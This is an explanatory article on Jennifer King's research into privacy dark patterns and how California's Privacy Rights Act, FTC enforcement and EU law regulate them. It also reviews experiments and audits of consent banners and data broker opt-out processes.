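# Jennifer King on privacy dark patterns and their regulation under the California Privacy Rights Act

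## What a privacy dark pattern is, and the California law that names it

A dark pattern is an interface design that benefits an online service by deceiving, coercing or manipulating people into choices they did not intend. Privacy dark patterns are those that obtain personal data or consent to its use, or that obstruct people trying to exercise a privacy right. Common examples are a cookie banner with a large "Accept" button and no visible way to refuse, and an opt-out form at the end of a long chain of menus. California voters put the term into state law in November 2020, when they approved the California Privacy Rights Act (CPRA).

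Jennifer King is an information scientist who studies dark patterns. According to the speaker's note in the Future of Privacy Forum's webinar slides, *Dark Patterns* (2021), she has done so for well over a decade, partly as an expert witness for state authorities and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. She worked in security and product management at internet companies, including Yahoo!, before taking a master's degree and a doctorate at Berkeley's School of Information. From 2018 to 2020 she was director of consumer privacy at a Stanford Law School center, and she is now the Privacy and Data Policy Fellow at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). The projects listed in her Stanford HAI profile, *Jennifer King*, range from genetic testing and location tracking to the use of consumer data for training AI models. They all concern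 what people understand and expect when they hand over data, and how far the product's design determines this.

### From design pattern to dark pattern

Designers usually build screens from standard components, such as the on/off toggle. These reusable solutions to common interface problems are called design patterns. The designer Harry Brignull introduced the term "dark pattern" in 2010 for "tricks used in websites and apps" that make people do things they had not meant to do, like buying or signing up for something.

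In *Dark Patterns & Manipulative Design*, a presentation to California's privacy regulator, King (2022) quoted a fuller definition from Brignull's website that depends on the designer's state of mind. Under this definition, dark patterns are "not mistakes", because someone has crafted them with a solid understanding of psychology and without the user's interests in mind. A confusing consent screen that a rushed team produced by accident would therefore not be a dark pattern, no matter how many people it misleads.

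King also presented a definition from *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* (Mathur, Mayer and Kshirsagar, 2021), which describes dark patterns as design choices that "benefit an online service by coercing, manipulating, or deceiving users" into unintended and potentially harmful decisions. Her slide is headed "Focus on outcomes, not intent". She had already adopted this definition with Adriana Stephan, an independent researcher. In *Regulating Privacy Dark Patterns in Practice* (2021), King and Stephan favor a legal test based on outcomes, so that a regulator doesn't have to establish what a designer intended.

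Another of King's slides, on A/B testing, helps explain why intent can be hard to find. In an A/B test, a company shows different users different versions of a screen and compares the versions on some measure. If the measure is the share of visitors who press "Accept", a team can end up with a manipulative banner that nobody planned.

Researchers do not agree on a definition. Mathur, Mayer and Kshirsagar compared 19 definitions and found that eight involved the designer's intent and ten included no element of benefit or harm. The word "dark" is also disputed. King told the regulator that critics found it unclear and worried about its unintended implications. She added that the proposed replacements also had a problem, because "deceptive" already has a legal meaning and "dark patterns" was by then in the law.

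### Deception, coercion and manipulation

The three verbs in King's preferred definition describe different wrongs. Deception makes someone believe something false. The Future of Privacy Forum slides describe a 2013 case in which the FTC alleged deception by Path, a social networking app. Path's "Add Friends" feature offered three options, only one of which was to search the user's contacts, but the app collected the contacts whichever option the user picked. Path settled for $800,000.

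In her slides, King follows a 2019 article by Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum in describing coercion as constraining a person's options until the only rational choice is the one the coercer wants. It need not involve any falsehood. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) give the example of an app that needs the user's location to find cheap gas nearby. If the company also demands consent to sell that location to data brokers, the user can refuse only by giving up the app. The regulations forbid this kind of bundling.

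Manipulation, as defined on the same slides, is hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how people decide, including heuristics (mental shortcuts for deciding quickly) and cognitive biases (systematic errors in thinking). France's data protection authority, the CNIL, has described a privacy version that it calls "last minute consent", in which a service asks for data when the user is hurrying to finish something else. The request may be accurate and the user may be free to decline, but the service exploits the user's hurry to get consent.

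Manipulation, the last category, is awkward because its definition on King's slide includes the word "intentionally", which brings intent back into a definition of dark patterns meant to focus on outcomes. Philosophers also disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden. Mathur, Mayer and Kshirsagar cite some who think it can be open. The dispute matters for designs such as "confirmshaming", where the wording on the button for refusing openly makes the user feel guilty. Persuasion is easier to separate from all three categories, at least in principle, because it appeals openly to a person's conscious judgment.

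### Five types of dark pattern in a cookie banner

Dark patterns tend to appear at decision points, where a person has to choose or act before going on. The cookie banner is probably the decision point people see most often. Cookies are small files that a website stores in a visitor's browser, and advertisers use some of them to follow people from site to site. In her slides, King sorts dark patterns into five types from an earlier study of shopping sites by Mathur and colleagues. A cookie banner can exhibit any of these types.

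An *asymmetric* banner makes one choice easier than the other. Mathur, Mayer and Kshirsagar reproduce one from the news site HuffPost. Visitors could accept tracking by pressing "OK", but to refuse it they had to start at "Manage Options" and go through seven screens.

A *covert* banner steers people without their noticing. For example, a site might always place "Yes" before "No" and then reverse the order on the screen about data, so that people who click out of habit choose the wrong button. California's regulations treat this switch as confusing to the consumer.

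A *restrictive* banner removes a choice. *Avoiding Dark Patterns* (2024), the California Privacy Protection Agency's advisory for businesses, includes a sample banner with a notice that visitors consent to cookies by using the site. The banner has an "OK" button and a link to the privacy policy, but no button for refusing.

These three types alter the user's set of choices, while the remaining two alter the information the user receives. An *information-hiding* banner obscures or delays something the visitor needs to know. Another sample in the advisory has buttons marked "Enhance my experience" and "Other choices", and visitors cannot tell from the first label that pressing the button means agreeing to data collection. A *deceptive* banner creates a false belief through a misleading statement or an omission. One example in the regulations is a countdown clock beside a consent request, with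 a warning that time is running out to get a discount that has no time limit.

Real banners often belong to more than one type. In their 2021 paper, Mathur, Mayer and Kshirsagar added a sixth type, disparate treatment, for designs that disadvantage one group of users relative to another, which they found mostly in games. They also pointed out that many dark patterns are entirely truthful. The HuffPost banner, for example, contained no lies but made refusing tedious.

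### Notice, consent and defaults

Such banners matter legally because of a system called notice and consent, in which a company publishes a description of its data practices and treats the user's acceptance as permission. But in the findings that open the *Text of the California Privacy Rights Act*, the state's voters declared that terms and policies are often complex and unclear, and that most consumers never have the time to read or understand them.

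An opt-in rule bars a company from using a person's data until that person agrees, while an opt-out rule allows the use until the person objects. The rules differ in their default, which determines what happens to the many people who do nothing. Behavioral economists know that automatically enrolling employees in retirement savings plans raises participation because it overcomes inertia. A company can use the same inertia to gather data. Bösch and colleagues, who compiled an early list of privacy dark patterns in 2016, included "bad defaults", preset options that ease or encourage the sharing of personal information.

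California mostly uses the opt-out rule. A business may sell an adult's personal information, or share it for advertising that follows people across sites, until that adult objects. But a business that knows a child is under 16 must first get an opt-in, according to *California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA)*, the California Attorney General's public guide to the law. The opt-in must come from a parent if the child is under 13, and otherwise from the child.

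### The definition in the statute

California's general privacy statute, the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), passed in 2018 and has been in force since 2020. It gave residents the right to learn what a business had collected about them, to have the business delete it, and to stop its sale. The CPRA, Proposition 24 on the 2020 ballot, amended the CCPA rather than creating a separate law, so officials still call the statute the CCPA. Its new privacy protections took effect on January 1, 2023.

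The amended statute, in Civil Code § 1798.140(l), defines a dark pattern as an interface "designed or manipulated with the substantial effect of subverting or impairing" a user's autonomy, decision-making or choice, and leaves further detail to regulation. Section 1798.140(h) defines consent as freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous agreement for a narrowly defined purpose. Accepting broad terms of use does not count as consent, and neither does closing or muting a piece of content. Under the same definition, "agreement obtained through use of dark patterns does not constitute consent." The regulations treat a business that used a dark pattern to get permission to sell someone's data as never having had that permission.

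The law firm DWT noted in *"Dark Patterns" Make Their Appearance in California's New Privacy Law* that no American law had expressly done this before. It also noted a parallel with the DETOUR Act, a 2019 US Senate bill that never passed, which covered interfaces with the "purpose or substantial effect" of impairing choice. The California definition refers to effect but not purpose, so King and Stephan read it as a test of outcomes. But it also includes the word "designed", and Mathur, Mayer and Kshirsagar counted the CPRA among the eight definitions that involve intent.

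The regulations mostly settle whether a dark pattern requires intent. Under § 7004(c), an interface is a dark pattern if it has the effect of substantially subverting or impairing choice, and the business's intent is a factor to consider but "not determinative". A business that created the effect by accident, knows about it and leaves it in place still has a dark pattern. The first sentence of § 7004(c) seems to also cover a business that neither intended the effect nor knows of it, though it is then hard to see why the drafters mentioned knowledge at all. The 2024 advisory is blunter ("Dark patterns are about effect, not intent"), but advisories of this kind do not interpret the law or bind anyone.

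The consent rule alone does not stop a business from selling the data of an adult who never opted out, because the business does not need consent to begin selling it. The rule applies where the law requires consent, such as for selling children's data, resuming sales of a person's data after they have opted out, or using data for a purpose incompatible with the one for which the business collected it. The regulations partly address this limit by applying the same design principles to opt-out requests. Under § 7004(a)(2), the more private path may not be longer, harder or more time-consuming than the less private one. A choice between "Accept All" and "More Information" fails that test, but it can pass if "Decline All" replaces "More Information".

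The law protects California residents only, and it generally leaves out nonprofits and government agencies. A for-profit company that does business in the state and decides how to use the personal information it collects has to comply if it meets any one of three thresholds, which the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* set out:

- annual revenue of at least $26.625 million, the figure since January 2025
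- buying, selling or sharing the personal information of at least 100,000 California residents or households
- earning half or more of its revenue from selling or sharing residents' personal information

The state's Attorney General and the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) both enforce the statute. Proposition 24 created the CPPA, which also writes the regulations and now also uses the name CalPrivacy. Individuals can sue only over certain data breaches, so a person misled by a dark pattern can complain to either body but cannot sue the company under this law.

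### The federal tests

Federal law has no counterpart to the California definition. The FTC relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits deceptive and unfair practices. A practice is deceptive if it would probably mislead a reasonable consumer in the same situation. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

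Path's alleged conduct easily fits the first test. The HuffPost banner does not fit either test very well, because it was truthful and the harm it did was a loss of privacy. But Mathur, Mayer and Kshirsagar observed in 2021 that the FTC had in recent years concentrated on significant injuries such as financial losses.

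## King and Stephan's legal argument and King's advice to regulators

King and Stephan wanted federal law to change mainly because of truthful but obstructive designs like the HuffPost banner. In their 2021 article, they recommended the CPRA's definition of dark patterns as a possible model for other lawmakers. They also wanted Congress to extend the FTC's authority to cover coercion and manipulation, and regulators to adopt performance-based standards, which set a measurable result and let the company choose the design.

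### Proving an effect instead of an intent

Privacy dark patterns are harder to identify than those in online shops. In her 2022 presentation to the CPPA, King listed the harm in shopping as lost money and the harm in consent screens as lost privacy and "over-disclosure of personal info". A shopper tricked by a site will usually find the charge on a card statement, but someone tricked into sharing a contact list with an app may never find out. To call the sharing excessive, a regulator also has to know how much that person would have shared on a fairer screen.

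Under the outcome test that King and Stephan favor, a regulator can prove a design's effect by showing people the screen and observing what they do. Proving intent usually requires material from inside the company, such as emails, test plans or designers' testimony.

Automated A/B testing makes intent even harder to identify. In Stanford HAI's *Can't Unsubscribe?* (2021), an interview about dark patterns, King said that companies use machine learning to generate and test thousands of versions of an ad or interface. Because the models typically optimize for clicks or attention, she thought it possible or even likely that the results would be "dark by design".

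But measuring a design's effect requires a baseline. If 90 percent of visitors accept cookies on a banner, that number alone doesn't show that the banner impaired anyone's choice. The regulator also needs to know how many would have accepted on a neutral banner, and it isn't obvious that neutral banners exist. King treated this as an open problem. In her slides for the Future of Privacy Forum's 2021 webinar, she included a consent screen and asked the audience to vote "yes", "no" or "uncertain" on whether it was neutral. She also asked whether neutral designs are "a realistic and enforceable option", and whether effect or intent is easier to measure and enforce.

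### How California's test changed

California already had a different test when the article came out. In March 2021, before the CPRA's changes took effect, the state's Attorney General completed a regulation under the original CCPA. It barred any opt-out method that either was "designed with the purpose" of subverting or impairing a consumer's choice or had the "substantial effect" of doing so. If a company designs its opt-out menus to confuse customers, but they get through them easily, the company has still violated the 2021 regulation because of its purpose. Under the CPRA's definition, the menus are probably not a dark pattern because they had no substantial effect.

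The 2021 regulation covered only requests to opt out of the sale of personal information, whereas the CPRA applied its definition to consent. The earlier rule was also more lenient. According to the National Law Review's *Dark Patterns Come to Light in California Data Privacy Laws*, a business that broke it had 30 days to fix its site or app before it could face penalties.

As of 2026, the CPPA's regulations treat intent only as a factor to weigh. Their symmetry rule would prohibit the maze because it bars a longer path to the more private choice. An official can check compliance by counting the screens on each path, without reading the company's emails or testing users.

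Other states have followed California, as King and Stephan hoped. *The New Consumer Data Privacy Trap*, a guide by the law firm Akin Gump, notes that Colorado adopted the same definition in 2021. Connecticut's 2022 law added "any practice the Federal Trade Commission refers to as a 'dark pattern'", so the FTC's use of the term can now affect what counts as consent there. Koley Jessen's *What are Dark Patterns?* lists Texas, New Jersey and Minnesota among the states that have since passed similar laws.

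### The FTC workshop of April 2021

The FTC held a public workshop on dark patterns on April 29, 2021. Its event page, *Bringing Dark Patterns to Light* (2021), described interfaces that can impair consumers' choices "intentionally or unintentionally", a description close to an effect standard. King spoke on the panel about how dark patterns affect consumers. The other panelists were law professor Ryan Calo, computer scientist Jonathan Mayer (a co-author of King's preferred definition) and Finn Lützow-Holm Myrstad of the Norwegian Consumer Council.

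Digiday's *Why the FTC is inspecting dark patterns in digital data privacy* reported the examples of coerced or manipulated disclosure that King gave the panel. They were settings that opt people into tracking by default, and requests for information that a system does not need in order to work, such as a mobile app asking for the user's location or a service asking for a phone number. She said such designs get people to disclose more than they would prefer, or to disclose something when they would rather disclose nothing.

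King went further in criticizing online consent in general, calling the existing mechanisms "pretty much a complete failure at this point". She considered it "potentially inherently manipulative" to have users press "I accept" when the company has made no attempt to explain the terms in a user-friendly way. If she is right, even an ordinary consent screen with two equal buttons might fail a standard based on a design's effect, and a law that voids consent obtained through dark patterns would then void much of the consent companies now rely on.

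King's remedy was human-centered design, which starts from what people need and can understand. She wanted companies to explain the terms of the exchange clearly when they ask for data, instead of putting the language of a legal contract on a screen as they do now. She saw promise in Apple's new requirement that app publishers ask people directly whether they want to be tracked across other apps, and called it a "live experiment". The advertising business had a reason to resist because, as Digiday noted, some publishers and advertising executives partly credited consent screens that made agreeing easier for the small effect of California's opt-outs on their revenue.

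### Whether the FTC needs new powers

On the morning of the workshop, David LeDuc, a vice president of the Network Advertising Initiative, a digital advertising trade group, published an op-ed opposing new legislation on dark patterns. He argued that the FTC's authority over unfair and deceptive practices was already sufficient, and that new laws could hinder legitimate companies trying to educate their customers. He wanted a federal privacy law, more money for enforcement and continued industry self-regulation.

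Hurwitz (2020) had made a more careful case for restraint in *Designing a Pattern, Darkly*. Hurwitz argued that the worst dark patterns almost certainly violate existing consumer protection law, so regulators should turn to that law first. For other dark patterns, Hurwitz would let the market and the design professions keep developing their own practices while Congress and regulators watch.

King agreed with part of this. In her Stanford interview, she said the FTC could act immediately against "the worst of the worst", for example by requiring timely notice before a subscription renews or requiring companies to make canceling as easy as signing up. She was unsure whether existing law supported action against subtler coercion and manipulation. King and Stephan are firmer in their article, arguing that because many dark patterns do not explicitly rely on deception, regulating them requires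 giving the FTC wider authority.

Yet the FTC can already act against practices that deceive nobody, because Section 5 also covers unfairness. King worked as an expert witness for the FTC in one such case, about children's unauthorized in-app purchases on Amazon's Kindle Fire tablet. She analyzed the purchase screens and thousands of customer complaints, according to the résumé attached to *Expert Report of Jennifer King, Ph.D* (King, 2022). Amazon argued that not asking for a password benefited customers because they liked a seamless experience. According to the FTC, the court answered that a company could offer a streamlined experience and still get informed consent for charges. The court found Amazon liable without a trial.

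That case was about money, but in *Arizona v. Google* King tried to show that the loss of privacy could meet a similar test. The state had sued Google under its Consumer Fraud Act for collecting users' location data, and it hired her to give an opinion on harm. She listed losses of privacy and autonomy, along with financial harms such as price discrimination and the use of customers' own data plans to transmit their locations. She concluded that consumers could not reasonably avoid the injury and that the benefits did not outweigh it, which are also elements of the FTC's unfairness test. If that reasoning holds, existing law covers more privacy harms than the article suggests. No court ruled on it, because Google settled for $85 million in October 2022, as the state's lawyers announced in Gallagher & Kennedy's *Google to Pay Record-Setting $85,000,000 Settlement to the State of Arizona* (2022).

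The FTC continued to use its existing powers. In September 2022 its staff published a report with the same title as the workshop. Chong and Lyon note in *Looking Beyond the Privacy Policy* (2023) that the staff flagged practices that obscure or subvert privacy choices, including repeated prompts. In *Dark Patterns Defined*, Smith (2023) put the settlements the FTC announced in late 2022 at $350 million and argued that they grew out of a decade of earlier enforcement.

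In October 2024 the FTC adopted a rule to make subscriptions as easy to cancel as to start, much as King had suggested. A federal appeals court struck the rule down on procedural grounds in July 2025. The FTC also sued Amazon over its Prime subscription. According to Expert Witness Profiler's *Human Factors Expert's Testimony on Dark Patterns Excluded*, the FTC alleged that the company enrolled people without their informed consent and did not give them a simple way to cancel. In September 2025 the FTC announced that Amazon would pay $2.5 billion to settle.

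These results support LeDuc and Hurwitz where a design costs people money. They offer less support in King and Stephan's harder case, a truthful consent screen through which people lose only their privacy, because the FTC must still show substantial injury before it can call such a screen unfair. Congress could remove that burden with a new ban on coercive or manipulative design that doesn't require proof of injury.

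### How to measure a dark pattern

Even with wider authority, the FTC would still have to prove that a given screen manipulates people. In the Arizona case, the state relied on another expert, Colin Gray, to identify dark patterns in Google's settings, and Google hired the marketing professor Donna Hoffman to rebut him. Hoffman (2022), in *Expert Rebuttal Report of Donna L. Hoffman, Ph.D*, called dark patterns a "nebulous and subjective construct lacking in reliability and validity". She objected that Gray had sorted screens into categories such as "sneaking" and "obstruction" without testing whether the screens had misled anyone. Hoffman was a paid witness for the defendant, but any regulator that relies on labels alone is open to the same objection.

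King had dealt with this problem in an earlier case involving Commerce Planet, an internet company. It offered a free "Online Auction Starter Kit" and then charged customers $29.95 to $59.95 a month unless they canceled within a short trial period. More than 500,000 people signed up. The FTC asked King, then a doctoral student, whether customers would understand what they were agreeing to. She carried out a usability inspection, in which an expert checks pages against known principles of how people read screens. She compared the method to a pilot's preflight checklist.

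King found that on the most common screen size of the time, visitors had to scroll to see the notice about monthly charges. The notice was in small blue type on a blue background, and it came after a link to the privacy policy, which in her research made people stop reading. The full terms were at least 6,000 words long. She concluded that "most people" would not know they had joined a paid program. Charles Gugliuzza, the former president of the company and the only defendant who had not settled, produced a screenshot from his own computer on which the notice was visible without scrolling. The judge replied that the test concerns a reasonable consumer and about half of users had the screen size King described.

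In its *Memorandum of Decision* (2012), the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California called King's testimony "on-point and persuasive" and ordered Gugliuzza to pay $18.2 million. But the judge had already found the pages misleading on their face and used her testimony as corroboration. King had inferred what most people would understand from the pages without testing this on anyone. The best evidence that the pages affected customers was the company's own sales, which fell sharply after it rewrote the pages to make the terms clear. That comparison was not a controlled experiment, since the company rewrote the pages after the FTC demanded information.

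Courts don't always accept an expert's interpretation of an interface. Before the Prime case settled, the judge barred one of Amazon's experts, Craig Rosenberg, from testifying. Swift (2025), in *Amazon loses 'dark patterns' expert in approaching trial against US FTC*, reported that the judge found his opinions on dark patterns "insufficiently reliable" because they weren't based on a method. The judge allowed a second Amazon expert to testify about a consumer survey.

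Performance-based standards would make this kind of measurement part of the rule. For example, a regulator might require that four in five people who press "Accept" can afterwards state what they agreed to. The company could then design the screen however it liked, and nobody would need to argue over whether the design counted as "sneaking". California's symmetry requirement is cheaper to enforce, but it governs the layout of the choice, so a banner can comply even if most visitors don't know what they are accepting. With a performance-based standard, though, someone has to choose the threshold, run the tests and stop companies from coaching people to pass. King asks in her slides who should do the measuring, and in 2021 she said that agencies like the FTC lacked this type of expertise.

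### Persuasion, and the advice to California's regulator

Measurement alone can't settle how much influence is too much, because effective advertisements also change what people choose. *Privately Policing Dark Patterns*, an article in the *Georgia Law Review*, identifies the difficulty of distinguishing persuasion from deception as a major obstacle to legislation in its abstract. King acknowledged in the Stanford interview that drawing the line between dark patterns and borderline ones is "quite honestly the core of the challenge of regulation", because context matters. She proposed that regulators start with the blatant cases and bring experts together to work through clear examples of the rest. The blatant cases she listed all involved purchases and subscriptions, so most of that work still had to be done for privacy.

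In her presentation to the CPPA on March 29, 2022, King suggested a way to make progress without first settling the philosophical question. She described a 2020 ordinance in Berkeley, California, that required larger grocery stores to remove unhealthy foods from their checkouts. Shoppers could still buy candy elsewhere in the store. The city changed the place where people were most open to influence, without having to decide whether candy displays there manipulated shoppers or merely tempted them. King advised the agency to consider similar "positive guidance/standards" for decision points online.

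Her slides from a Future of Privacy Forum talk earlier that month include a clearer version of a confusing opt-out switch. Some sites let users stop the sale of their personal data with an on/off switch labeled "Do Not Sell", but users could not easily tell whether "on" allowed sales or stopped them. King's version replaces the label with the question "May we sell your personal information?" and spells out the current answer beside the switch. She added that radio buttons, where the user picks one of two written answers, might be even better.

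She also advised the CPPA to hire people who could assess manipulative design, to examine companies' use of personal data to influence decisions, not just consent, and to give the public a way to report harms. She was helping to run a tip line at Stanford where people could submit dark patterns they had seen. But the FTC had pointed out in its questions for the workshop that people who do not notice a dark pattern are unlikely to complain about it.

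The agency's later regulations and its 2024 advisory include guidance for decision points, with examples of acceptable and unacceptable buttons, but the timing doesn't show that King's advice was the cause.

### A comparison with Europe

Lechevalier (2024) describes the EU's rules on dark patterns as relatively precise and American lawmakers as more restrained. But King and Eli MacKinnon, a recent Stanford graduate, found large gaps in both of the EU laws they examined in June 2022, when one was still in draft (MacKinnon and King 2022, *Do the DSA and DMA Have What It Takes*).

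The Digital Markets Act (DMA) uses nearly the same words as the CPRA about impairing "user autonomy, decision-making, or choice". But it applies only when "gatekeepers", the very large companies that control access to a market, use a design to get around the act's other obligations. The Digital Services Act (DSA) bans deceptive and manipulative interfaces on online platforms, but not on services such as web hosts and internet providers. It also exempts any practice already covered by the EU's data protection regulation or its directive on unfair commercial practices. Cookie banners mostly fall under the data protection regulation, so the DSA's ban adds little on the privacy dark patterns that California's definition was written for. MacKinnon and King thought enforcement under the two older laws had been weak.

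King and Stephan saw more promise in the EU Digital Services Act's requirement that very large platforms assess the risks of their own design, including their algorithms. They argued that manipulation was moving from fixed screens to feeds and interfaces that adjust to each user's data. They read the requirement as covering these too, which American regulators had not yet addressed.

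## What experiments, audits and enforcement cases show about privacy interfaces

Showing that a privacy interface has the "substantial effect" in California's definition of a dark pattern requires comparing it with a neutral interface. Companies that run A/B tests can make this comparison, but they have good reasons to keep the results secret. Researchers and regulators mostly have to study the interfaces from outside the companies.

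### An experiment with a control group

Luguri and Strahilevitz (2019), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, offered the first public evidence of how well dark patterns work. They told a representative sample of American consumers that they had been automatically enrolled in an identity theft protection plan, then randomly varied what people had to do to decline it. The control group could accept or decline. The mild dark pattern recommended accepting and replaced the decline button with "Other options", so declining took extra steps. In the aggressive version, people who kept trying to decline also had to sit through screens about the dangers of identity theft.

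The article appeared in the *Journal of Legal Analysis* in 2021 with these acceptance rates, from which the other columns follow:

| Group | Accepted the plan | Compared with control | Extra acceptances per 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 11.3% | – | – |
| Mild dark patterns | 25.8% | 2.3 times | 14.5 |
| Aggressive dark patterns | 41.9% | 3.7 times | 30.6 |

A regulator could test a suspect consent screen the same way, by showing it to one random group and a neutral version to another. If the results matched those of the mild group, 258 of every 1,000 people shown the suspect screen would accept, compared with 113 of every 1,000 shown the neutral one. At least 145 of the 258, or 56 percent, would have accepted because of the design.

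In an August 2019 draft, Luguri and Strahilevitz proposed making a dark pattern automatically unlawful if it more than doubled the rate of acceptance, because any given acceptance would then be more likely than not a product of the design. Both versions they tested would have broken this rule. They conceded that it would miss some bad designs, and they left it out of the published article's section on where to draw the line.

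The rule would be particularly weak for privacy. Few people want a dubious identity theft plan, so acceptance had plenty of room to double. But if 60 percent of visitors accept cookies on a neutral banner, no design can double that. A banner that raised acceptance to 95 percent would pass, even though it changed the choices of at least 35 visitors in every 100, more than the aggressive screens did. If the regulator counted refusals instead, they would fall from 40 percent to 5 percent, an eightfold drop. The statute doesn't specify which measure to use or how large a change has to be. Statistical significance can't serve as the threshold, since a site with millions of visitors can detect changes far too small to call substantial.

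The result also depends on the neutral screen used for comparison. Even the control group was told that they were already enrolled, and defaults of that kind tend to keep people in. Both sets of dark patterns might have shown larger effects if the comparison screen had just asked people whether they wanted the plan.

The experiment was also about a purchase, so its acceptance rates don't carry over to a cookie banner. Strahilevitz later tested privacy choices directly in *Can Consumers Protect Themselves Against Dark Patterns?*, written with Matthew Kugler, Marshini Chetty and Chirag Mahapatra. They built dark patterns into the privacy settings of a video-streaming site. People gave up personal information even when the researchers had asked them to protect as much of it as possible. This is better evidence for privacy law than the purchase experiment, though the site was invented.

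Apple's tracking prompt, which King called a "live experiment" in 2021, provides some evidence from real phones. Gueorguieva, King and colleagues (2026) note in *Privacy Without Remedy* that few people limited tracking when the option was deep in the iPhone's settings, but use of it soared once people saw the choice in a dialog box when they first opened an app. They take this as evidence against the "privacy paradox", the argument that people say they value privacy but their behavior shows they don't. However, Apple changed the default as well as the visibility of the choice, since apps now needed permission to track, so the increase doesn't show how much each change contributed.

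Luguri and Strahilevitz also found that the aggressive dark patterns provoked a strong backlash among the people who saw them, but the mild ones did not. Less educated people were significantly more susceptible to the mild dark patterns. An agency that waits for complaints will therefore tend to hear about the crudest designs and miss subtler ones that affect people who may be least able to resist them.

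### An audit of 330 websites

An audit has the opposite strengths. Researchers examine real privacy interfaces, but they don't observe ordinary people using them.

In *Dark Patterns in the Opt-Out Process*, Tran, Mehrotra and colleagues (2024) tried to opt out of the sale of personal information on 330 popular websites. They started with 1,000 leading sites in categories such as retail and finance, kept the 542 that displayed an opt-out link to a visitor from California, and then removed those that the CCPA probably didn't cover. In March 2024 one researcher went through every opt-out process as a fictional Californian, while software recorded each click. A second researcher independently labeled the dark patterns from screenshots, and a third settled disagreements. The team tracked the resulting emails for two months, because some obstacles appear only after a person submits the form.

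The websites resolved 245 of the 330 requests, or 74 percent. The researchers couldn't submit 37, often because the page was broken or told them to call or send an email. Another 48 were incomplete or had an unknown status at the end. For 51 of the resolved requests, the site replied that it had no record of the person, as one would expect with a fictional customer. For most of the others, the site confirmed the opt-out, but the researchers couldn't see whether the company had stopped selling data.

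Tran and colleagues examined the whole request process on 292 sites and found at least one dark pattern on 200 of them. The most common, on 71 sites, was requiring users to confirm their identity by phone or email. Another 62 sites left users unsure whether the request had worked, and 56 required nine clicks or more. The researchers chose nine because it was one standard deviation above the average, so the threshold identifies sites that are worse than their peers but gives little indication of how many clicks it takes before people give up.

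Some of these designs were legal. California's regulations forbid identity checks for opt-outs, but Tran and colleagues found no explicit rule against CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to screen out bots. The rules at the time also did not require a site to confirm that an opt-out had gone through.

The audit also helps assess Hoffman's objection in the Arizona case that dark pattern labels are subjective. Tran and colleagues measured how often the two labelers agreed using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Kappa was 0.93 for asymmetric choices but only 0.18 for confusing ones, so Hoffman's criticism is fair for some labels but not others. Two officials can easily agree that refusing takes more clicks than accepting, but to show that a screen confuses people, they would do better to test it with users.

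Tran and colleagues thought opt-outs had improved since the CPRA took effect. In a 2020 Consumer Reports study, volunteers had succeeded with only about 40 percent of their requests. The comparison is weak evidence that the law made a difference, because those volunteers were contacting data brokers, which may always have been harder to deal with than popular retail and news sites.

### Data brokers and the 9 percent figure

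Data brokers collect and sell information about people they have no direct relationship with, so someone who wants to opt out may never have heard of the company holding the data. California's Delete Act of 2023 requires brokers to register with the CPPA and to publish how many privacy requests they receive each year.

King and three colleagues read the websites of all 522 data brokers registered in 2025, once before the July 2025 reporting deadline and again at least 45 days after it. Only 9.2 percent had published all the required figures, and 45 percent had published none. The policy brief *Regulating Data Brokers in the Age of AI* (Gueorguieva, King and colleagues, August 2026) summarizes the results.

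The title of Stanford University's *Study finds only 9% of data brokers follow California’s privacy law* (2026) overstates the finding. The 9 percent figure measures whether brokers published statistics about requests, and a broker could fail to do so while still offering a simple opt-out form. According to Gueorguieva and colleagues, brokers face fines of $200 a day for not registering but none for leaving out the statistics, which may explain the low rate. In Stanford HAI's *Companies That Buy and Sell Your Data Are Not Following California’s Strict Privacy Laws*, King called the rate "surprisingly low" and acknowledged that brokers might still be working out how to report.

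The evidence on interfaces comes from a separate part of the study. The team took a random sample of 250 brokers, 50 from those that had reported nothing and 50 from each quarter of the rest, ranked by the number of requests they received. They examined each broker's request process and weighted the results to represent all 522. The following table separates duties that brokers simply neglected from obstacles in the interface:

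| Finding | Share of brokers | Kind of problem |
|---|---|---|
| Did not publish all required figures | 91% | Plain non-compliance |
| Offered no way to exercise at least one of six privacy rights | 43% | Plain non-compliance |
| Had a broken link or an invalid email address or phone number | 10% | Usually plain non-compliance |
| Required identity checks for requests that need none | 37% | Obstacle that the rules forbid |
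| Made users search or scroll through information after clicking to submit a request | 30% | Obstacle that the team classed as a violation |
| Required repeated or separate forms for the same details | 43% | Obstacle that the team classed as friction |
| Asked for sensitive or hard-to-find information, such as a device ID | 20% | Obstacle that the team classed as friction |

Even an accidental broken link could count as a dark pattern if the company knowingly leaves it in place. Of the data brokers studied, 72 percent did something the team considered a violation of the CCPA, and 64 percent had at least one feature that added friction. About a fifth used CAPTCHAs, and one made users solve eight in a row, including math problems.

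The brief also reports that brokers with less friction received more requests, but the full paper gives more mixed evidence of an effect on users. Brokers with fewer requests were more likely to leave out some of the rights (55 percent, against 18 percent of those with more requests). However, a broker that offers no form for a request will receive fewer of them. CAPTCHAs were more common among the busier brokers (33 percent, against 14 percent of the rest), perhaps because brokers add them when they get a lot of requests. The two groups add up to all 250 brokers, so they must include the 50 that reported no figures, presumably in the lower group.

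The figures aren't very reliable either. When the team later compared the 2024 statistics brokers published with those they submitted to the state, only 27 of 457 brokers had identical numbers in both.

A team at the University of California, Irvine, had already tested one part of brokers' compliance with the two laws, although the brief says no other researchers had studied it. For *Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers’ CCPA Compliance*, Van Kempen, Bagayatkar and colleagues (2025) spent roughly seven months sending requests to all 543 brokers then on the register. UC Irvine (2025) described the result as "rampant noncompliance". The study tested whether brokers answered people who asked for their data, which researchers can't establish by inspecting the request form.

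King and her co-authors want California to require standard templates for privacy requests. They argue that companies have used their freedom over design to invent new kinds of friction while keeping to the letter of the law. In 2021, King and Stephan had recommended performance-based standards instead.

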